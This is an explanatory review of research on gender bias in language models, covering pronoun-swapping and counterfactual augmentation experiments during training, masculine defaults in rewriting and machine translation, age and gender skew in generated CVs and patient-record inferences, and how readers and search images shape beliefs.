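Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a family of models for experiments like this. They trained all of the models on public text in the same known order and saved copies throughout training. To test the effect of pronouns, they returned to a copy from shortly before the end and repeated the rest of the training with the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones.

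They did this for the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) in models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They also tried the last 21% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

They then reversed the usual WinoBias question. Given a sentence about, say, a mover and a librarian, the model had to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 is the score for random guessing.

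The score fell in every model. In the largest one, it fell so far that the model favored pronouns that contradict the stereotype. Bias also fell at every size on CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares the probabilities of more and less stereotyped sentences. The drop was largest in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the patterns in their text more thoroughly, including the altered ones. Training on the altered text barely affected how well the models predicted words in a separate test.

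The experiment shows that pronouns in the training text affect the pronouns a model prefers. It is less clear whether it weakened the link between jobs and gender. Replacing "he" everywhere raises the overall ratio of "she" to "he", which makes "her" more likely for every job. A model that always answered "her" would match the stereotype for every job stereotyped as female and for none stereotyped as male. If the test has equal numbers of each, that model would score 0.5 and appear unbiased. A general shift toward "her" could therefore explain a fall toward 0.5, but not a clear fall below it, which the largest model seems to have had.

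The altered text was also inconsistent, because the researchers replaced pronouns but not names or nouns. A passage could introduce a king called Henry and then refer to him as "she". The models may have learned, in part, that pronouns are a poor guide to gender.

### Replacing pronouns only near certain jobs

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change. They tested two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on paired sentences from WinoBias, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Each model had to say which of the two people the pronoun referred to. The researchers chose pairs for which a model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't.

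They then went back to a slightly earlier copy of the model and altered the text it would be trained on next. In documents that mentioned the male-dominated jobs from those sentences, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. In a separate experiment, they did the reverse in documents that mentioned the female-dominated jobs. The rest of the text and its order stayed the same.

| Model | Pronouns changed to | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
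|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Feminine | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Masculine | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Feminine | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Masculine | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in all four experiments. It shrank more in the smaller model, which was also more biased at the start. The paper plots these reductions but doesn't give the numbers. The larger model was tested on only 18 sentence pairs, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by almost 6 percentage points.

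When researchers choose only the pairs on which a model showed a stereotype, the gap on those pairs is 100 points by construction, so any random change in the model can only reduce it. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even exact repeats of the same training gave different results, because of small variations in how the work runs across many processors. They therefore also repeated the training on the unaltered text. They ran each condition three times and compared the averages, so the reduction they report is the part beyond this random change.

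This test is better evidence about occupational associations than the one in *Pythia*, because a general preference for "she" wouldn't favor either of the two jobs. The model's answer changes only if it links the pronoun less strongly with one job or more strongly with the other. Less than 1% of the tokens had changed, and only for a short stretch of training.

The pronouns near a job title are still not the only cause. Nadkarni and colleagues say their results rule out a single cause in any of their experiments, which also covered factual knowledge. The evidence is clearest for facts such as "The capital city of France is Paris". When they removed every document that mentioned both names from the stretch of training just before a model learned the fact, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only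 when they removed every document with either name, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text.

A stereotype could survive the pronoun changes for similar reasons. The model had already been trained on a lot of unaltered text about the same jobs. Names, words such as "husband", and text about similar jobs also remained. The matching was loose too, because it counted any document that contained the job and a pronoun, even if the pronoun referred to someone else.

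### A short stretch of a long history

Both experiments changed a small part of training and tested the models straight afterwards. Nadkarni and colleagues altered 500 training steps of the smaller model and 150 of the larger one, all near the beginning. The stereotype might have returned if they had continued training on ordinary text. Biderman and colleagues altered the end of training, so no later training could undo the change. The effect on their models might have been strong because the altered text came last. If so, the same change halfway through training would have had less effect on the finished model.

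Neither experiment can therefore show what share of a finished model's stereotype comes from pronouns, or when in training the stereotype forms. The models had already learned associations from earlier text when the changes began, and those associations affect how a model learns from later text. The researchers also didn't put the altered models through post-training, which in an assistant could outweigh the whole effect of the changes.

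Answering these questions would require training a model from the start on altered text. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took 33,500 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), and repeating 7% of that would take about 2,300. Experiments that cover all of training have therefore mostly used much smaller models.

### Adding gender-swapped copies

The usual way to alter a whole training set is counterfactual data augmentation. For each sentence with a gendered word, a program adds a copy with the gender reversed. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of adding "the woman programmed at her computer" to a text that contains "the guy programmed at his computer". A variant called counterfactual data substitution replaces randomly chosen sentences with their gender-reversed versions, so the text doesn't grow.

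Adding more text about women changes only the overall pronoun ratio, but adding copies of the text with the genders swapped also changes the associations between gender and occupation. If "nurse" appears with "she" 75 times and with "he" 25 times, the copies add 25 uses of "she" and 75 of "he", for a total of 100 each. The same happens for every other job, so perfect copies leave no job associated with either gender and make the overall pronoun ratio even.

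Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). They found that gender bias grew during ordinary training as the model's predictions improved, as one would expect if the bias helps to predict the text. Training with swapped copies counteracted this growth and preserved accuracy.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested adding gender-swapped copies of sentences from the start of training. They used a small relative of BERT that trains on about 100 million words in about 30 GPU-hours, compared with over 500 for BERT. Male terms made up 2.07% of its training text and female terms 1.03%. Adding the copies enlarged the text by about 59%, less than the usual doubling reported in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), because sentences without gendered words need no copy.

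Bias in the original model appeared early in training. With the swapped copies, bias didn't grow steadily as usual. The model trained on them was slower to learn some aspects of language but nearly caught up with longer training. To check whether repetition alone could explain the result, Trhlik and colleagues also duplicated the same number of random sentences. That slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only slightly. Repeating the swapped training with different random starting points gave similar results.

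This experiment covers all of pretraining, unlike the pronoun replacements in larger models. But its bias score averages two general tests of stereotyped sentences, so it doesn't measure stereotypes about jobs separately. The model also fills in blanks instead of writing text. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such small models to find promising methods, which researchers would then have to confirm on larger ones.

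### Spinsters of Science

Swapping words from a list produces mistakes. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows a biography in which Amy received "her Bachelor of Science" and a swapped version in which Frank received "his Spinster of Science". In another sentence, which begins "When he was just a kid, Mark", the program changed "he" to "she" but left Mark's name. Training on enough sentences like that would teach a model to ignore names when it chooses pronouns.

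Grammar also makes it harder to swap gendered words. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and "his" to "her" or "hers", so Nadkarni and colleagues had to analyse each sentence's grammar before changing possessive pronouns. Some sentences have no sensible counterpart. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (Thakur, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "She needs to see a gynecologist". Swapping can also make a true statement false. For example, a sentence about the first woman to win a prize becomes one about the first man, who may have won it decades earlier.

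A language model can write the swapped sentences instead, and it avoids some of these errors. The model in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator* kept Frank's Bachelor of Science and renamed Mark as Helen, but it also changed Frank's second degree from a Bachelor of Nursing to a Master of Nursing.

Trhlik and colleagues tried a broader version of this, using a model to rewrite the training text and change references to gender and race at random. Bias fell more than with simple swapping, and performance improved slightly. They suggest that the rewritten text was more varied, and that rewriting may have repaired some badly written sentences.

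### Altering a finished model

Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive for most purposes, so many researchers continue training a finished model on a small amount of altered text. Thakur and colleagues did this with BERT, using as few as 10 examples. They looked for text on which the model's predictions differed most between male and female words, then replaced the gendered words with either neutral words such as "they" or phrases such as "he or she". The table compares both versions with swapped copies, using 100 examples each. For the two bias scores, 50 means no preference for the stereotype. The last column shows how often BERT rated a meaningful sentence more likely than a meaningless one.

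| Change | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Meaningful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2% |
| Swapped copies | 60.0 | 56.1 | 83.5% |
| "They" | 60.8 | 56.5 | 83.6% |
| "He or she" | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7% |

Replacing each pronoun with a phrase such as "he or she" reduced bias most but also did the most damage, which Thakur and colleagues attribute to the awkward sentences that result. Swapped copies and neutral words had little effect on bias and did little damage. Even the largest reduction removed less than half of the bias on either test, though a hundred examples are few compared with the text BERT had already been trained on.

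Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute the damage from swapping to the difference between the swapped text and the model's original training text. Swapped sentences contain word sequences that are rare in ordinary writing, and training on them shifts the model's predictions in general, not only for gender. The researchers have a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the sentences whose meaning the smaller model is least certain about, for example the worst 30%. In tests on five small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, they report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language ability.

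The larger model has gender associations too, and it could bring them into the new text through the context it adds. Given a swapped sentence about a male nurse, for example, it might add a remark about how unusual he is. Trhlik and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they had a large model rewrite offensive sentences in their training text. Bias fell surprisingly little, and less than when they deleted those sentences, perhaps because the rewriting had added the large model's own biases.

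## Rewriting, translation and CVs: everyday tasks and their readers

People also use language models for everyday tasks, such as rewriting a message, translating a document or drafting a CV. The text is often about a real person, and its readers may know nothing else about that person.

### Rewriting a message

The rewriting test by Kotek and colleagues comes close to this kind of work. A hundred people from Ireland, India and the United States wrote its 640 texts, which average 66 words. The texts resemble emails, messages and notes, and include slang, emojis and run-on sentences.

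When the source used "he" or "she" for the main person, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash misgendered that person in under 5% of rewrites. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, and for stereotyped jobs the added gender always matched the stereotype.

In one of the texts, a social worker visits a family to discuss money for making a grandmother's house more accessible. The money was meant for a ramp and shower rails, not for the extension the family had been planning. The writer says "the social worker" throughout and gives no hint of gender. In Gemini's comic version, the visitor becomes an inspector general who honours the family with "her presence" and is later called "the nice lady".

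The results for jobs rest on only 60 of the 640 texts, those that combine a stereotyped job with "they" or no pronoun. Of these, 30 have male-typed jobs and 30 have female-typed ones. Two models rewrote each text with two prompts, and the resulting 240 rewrites are enough to show a direction but not to rank individual jobs.

The models made fewer such changes for jobs than for titles such as "Mrs." and family terms such as "husband". Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have already adjusted how models treat jobs, because the standard pronoun-resolution tests use them. But "Mrs." is much stronger evidence of gender than "nurse", so even a model without that adjustment would probably add more pronouns after titles.

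Some rewrites removed a person's gender. For example, a florist and a hairdresser, both called "he" in the source, became "they". Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the person's gender contradicted the stereotype or the job had no gender stereotype. Such cases were rare, but they can make a set of texts more stereotyped even when every "he" and "she" is correct, because male florists become "they" while female florists remain "she".

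### Why translation forces a choice

A model can leave gender out when it rewrites English, but often can't when it translates. Basque has no grammatical gender and uses the same pronouns for women and men, so a Basque sentence about a nurse may not show the nurse's gender. Job titles in Spanish and German usually do show gender (a nurse in Spanish is "el enfermero" or "la enfermera"), so a model translating the sentence into either language normally has to choose one.

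A translator into English can more easily avoid choosing a gender, usually by using "they" or repeating the job title. Translation programs have often picked one anyway. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of two Turkish sentences, "O bir hemşire. O bir doktor", in which "o" can mean "he" or "she". Google Translate turned them into "She is a nurse. He is a doctor".

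In an early large-scale audit, *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles into simple sentences in 12 languages and translated them into English with Google Translate in April 2018. The translations had a male pronoun 58.9% of the time, a female one 11.8% and a neutral one 15.9%. Women held about 41% of these jobs in the United States.

These figures show both the masculine default and the occupational association. Among translations with "he" or "she", "she" made up 17% overall, 32% for healthcare jobs and 6% for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Healthcare jobs got "she" more often than other jobs did, but they still got "he" about twice as often as "she".

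The pronoun also depended on the source language. About 34% of the Hungarian sentences were translated with "she", but none of the Japanese ones were, although the jobs were the same. Some of the Hungarian sentences may not have been neutral. For "nurse", the researchers' example uses "ápolónő", which ends in the Hungarian word for "woman", so "she" was the right translation. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, later compared translations from Hungarian with employment figures and a survey of how Hungarians see various jobs. Google Translate's pronouns were closer to the survey than to the employment figures.

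### Recent translation systems

In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns, including Persian, Finnish and Indonesian. Their test sentences mention a man and a woman, then use a pronoun that could refer to either. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

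GPT-4 got 89% of sentences right when the context indicated the person's gender. For example, if Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, the pronoun should be "she". GPT-4 scored close to zero when the context left the gender open, partly because the answer key contains translations such as "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write. Zahraei and Emami trained a smaller translation model to produce such translations, which raised its accuracy on their test to 88% but slightly lowered its general translation quality.

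Newer models also default to the masculine. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French with systems that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate. All the systems favoured masculine forms, even for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women in the Basque Country. However, how the systems ranked jobs by gender partly matched local employment figures. GPT-5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.49 for its Spanish translations, compared with 0.19 for Claude.

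Spanish and French also use the masculine as the general form for a person of unknown gender, so part of the lean toward masculine translations comes from grammatical convention rather than an assumption about housekeepers. The convention can't explain the one consistent exception: several systems mostly translated "nurse" as feminine.

Murillo and colleagues describe that exception as very weak, based on the score

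share of a gender in the translations / its share in the workforce − 1

In Spanish, the score was 0.18 for female nurses and 23.4 for male housekeepers. But the highest possible score depends on the job. Only 3.5% of housekeepers are men, so the score for male housekeepers could reach 1/0.035 − 1 = 27.6. If 85% of nurses are women, a system that made every nurse a woman would score only 1/0.85 − 1 = 0.18. The low score for nurses is compatible with a very strong stereotype.

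English "they" causes the same difficulty in Italian, where most job titles have a gender. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in test sentences about jobs. Llama 2, a small model from 2023, used the masculine for 85% of the workers it gave a gender to. A version trained further on translated text did the same, and a version also trained to follow translation instructions used the masculine for 75%.

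These models often ignored a gender that the English stated. When the original sentence had "she", Llama 2 produced a feminine job title only 23% of the time, and the instruction-trained version 52%. The scoring software found no gender in roughly a tenth of the translations and counted those as wrong, but most of the errors must be misgendering. Misgendering was far more common here than in the rewriting test, though the models in that test were larger and didn't have to change the job titles.

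### What a wrong translation costs

A masculine default makes extra work for anyone who needs a text about a woman. In *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues had 88 people correct Google Translate's output so that the people in it were either women or men. Most participants were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students. Each participant worked on both genders but never corrected the same sentence twice. The table gives the total time in hours and minutes, and the number of sentences that needed a change, for sets of 250 sentences translated from English.

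| Text and target language | Time, women | Time, men | Changed, women | Changed, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies that state gender, Italian | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Talks in the first person, Italian | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Biographies that leave gender open, Italian | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| The same kind, Spanish | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| The same kind, German | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
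| The same kind, Italian, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long. The difference was smallest when the English stated the gender, but it didn't disappear. Common automatic measures of bias didn't reflect these differences in effort.

This gap is a measured loss to users, in time or in a translator's fee. The researchers used only sentences that need a gendered translation, so the size of the gap applies to texts like biographies and CVs, while a washing machine manual would show no gap.

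### CVs

A CV needs dates as well as a name, so a model that drafts one also implies the applicant's age. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations in June 2024. Most of the prompts included one of 32 names, half of them women's, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age.

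Invented applicants with a woman's name were on average 1.6 years younger than those with a man's name, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the model chose the name itself, the men were still 1.3 years older.

Online material has a similar slant. Guilbeault and colleagues examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos, and women were younger than men in every collection. On the film site IMDb, where the celebrities' real ages are known, the gap was 6.5 years. US census figures show no clear age difference between women and men at work. The pattern also appears in text, where GPT-2 Large associated roles more strongly with old age the more strongly it associated them with men (a correlation of 0.87). The researchers also report that the gap in images is starkest for high-status occupations, but that relationship is slight (a correlation of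 0.08).

The researchers then had the model score its CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 0.8 points over twenty years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. A difference of less than a point could still matter to an employer who ranks many similar applicants by score, but no employers took part, so any effect on hiring is an inference. Real applicants also supply their own dates, so invented dates matter most when somebody gives a model a name and a job and uses the draft with few changes.

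### Patient records

Medical notes often mention a patient's job, and a model may infer gender from it. For *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues took the social history from 958 French hospital records and removed the signs of gender. The word for a nurse, for example, became "infirmier/infirmière". Nine models then rated each patient's gender from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain.

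Most models linked manual workers with men, and office, sales and service employees with women. They also tended to link retirement, tobacco and alcohol with men. Nine young adults, including university students, rated 100 of the same records. Five relied on stereotypes and four mostly stayed neutral. As a group, they made associations between jobs and gender similar to those the models made.

Most of the models leaned male overall, but the study's summary score makes it hard to tell by how much. The score is the typical distance of the ratings from 4,

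√(average of (rating − 4)²)

with a plus sign if the ratings lean male on average and a minus sign if they lean female. Men were 52% of the patients. A model that identified every patient correctly and with full confidence would give 52% of them a 7 and 48% a 1, and would score +3, the most male score possible. The score of 2.25 for Llama 3.1 8B therefore mixes how far the model leans male with how willing it is to guess.

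Ngo and colleagues worry about wrong diagnoses, and they show one case in which a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male. But their main experiment tested guesses about gender rather than diagnoses, and a model that can make such guesses may not use them when it reads a patient's symptoms.

### What readers assume

Readers have gender associations too. *Biased inferences about gender from names* (Gardner and Brown-Schmidt, 2024) reviews experiments in which people read more slowly when a pronoun contradicted a job stereotype, such as "she" for an engineer or "he" for a nurse. The usual explanation is that readers assume a gender as soon as they see the job title and have to revise it when they reach the pronoun. They make this assumption even when gender is irrelevant to the text.

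When no stereotype suggests a character's gender, people tend to assume a man. In earlier studies, about 75% of participants thought a character with a gender-neutral name and no gendered pronouns was male. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt had people complete short texts about a person introduced only by surname, such as "Smith". The completions used "he" 82% of the time and "she" 8%. Even when the text gave a first name, participants used "she" less often than the name's usual gender would predict.

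Readers may therefore still picture a man when a model avoids pronouns. The participants in these experiments did not read text written by a language model, but the habit concerns unnamed or neutrally named people in general, so it probably extends to such text.

The same habit affects what people write, so the text models learn from can under-represent women even compared with what its writers believe. In one experiment that Gardner and Brown-Schmidt describe, people estimated that 49% of bakers are women, but others who continued a story about a baker used "she" about 30% of the time. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, people gave Hillary Clinton a 50% to 60% chance of winning, but participants who completed a sentence about the next president used "she" about 10% of the time and "they" about half the time.

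### Do skewed results change beliefs?

Experiments on this question have mostly used pictures from search engines, so they apply to generated text only by analogy. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries, and later did the same for 52. The share of men in the results was higher for countries with more gender inequality.

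They then tested whether such results influence people. They showed 130 Americans pictures of workers in four jobs that few would know, including "peruker", an old word for a wigmaker. For each job, participants were randomly shown either nine men for every woman or equal numbers. Beforehand, most people thought a worker in these jobs was more likely to be a man. Afterwards, 58% chose a woman as more likely if they had seen equal numbers, compared with 31% if they had seen mostly men.

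Participants also chose between a male and a female candidate for each job. Seeing pictures with equal numbers of men and women raised the share who chose the woman by about 25 percentage points. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, pictures of mostly women also made participants more likely to choose the woman.

Participants were randomly assigned to see different pictures, so the pictures caused the difference in their choices. The effect on everyday beliefs is probably smaller, since participants knew almost nothing else about the jobs and answered straight after seeing the pictures. The hiring was also imaginary, and Vlasceanu and Amodio note that real decisions are often more complex. An earlier study by Kay, which *Representativeness and face-ism* cites, found that image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7%.

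Guilbeault and colleagues ran a similar experiment on age with 459 people. One group searched Google for pictures of occupations, and the other for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Both groups then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. In the first group, those who had picked a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.5 years lower than those who had picked one of a man.

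That figure overstates the effect of the search, because participants chose the pictures themselves. Someone who already imagined a young woman in the job may have picked a matching picture. Even in the group that saw no pictures of workers, people who thought a job was mostly female gave ages 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. The gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that had searched for workers, and that difference is a better estimate of the search's effect.
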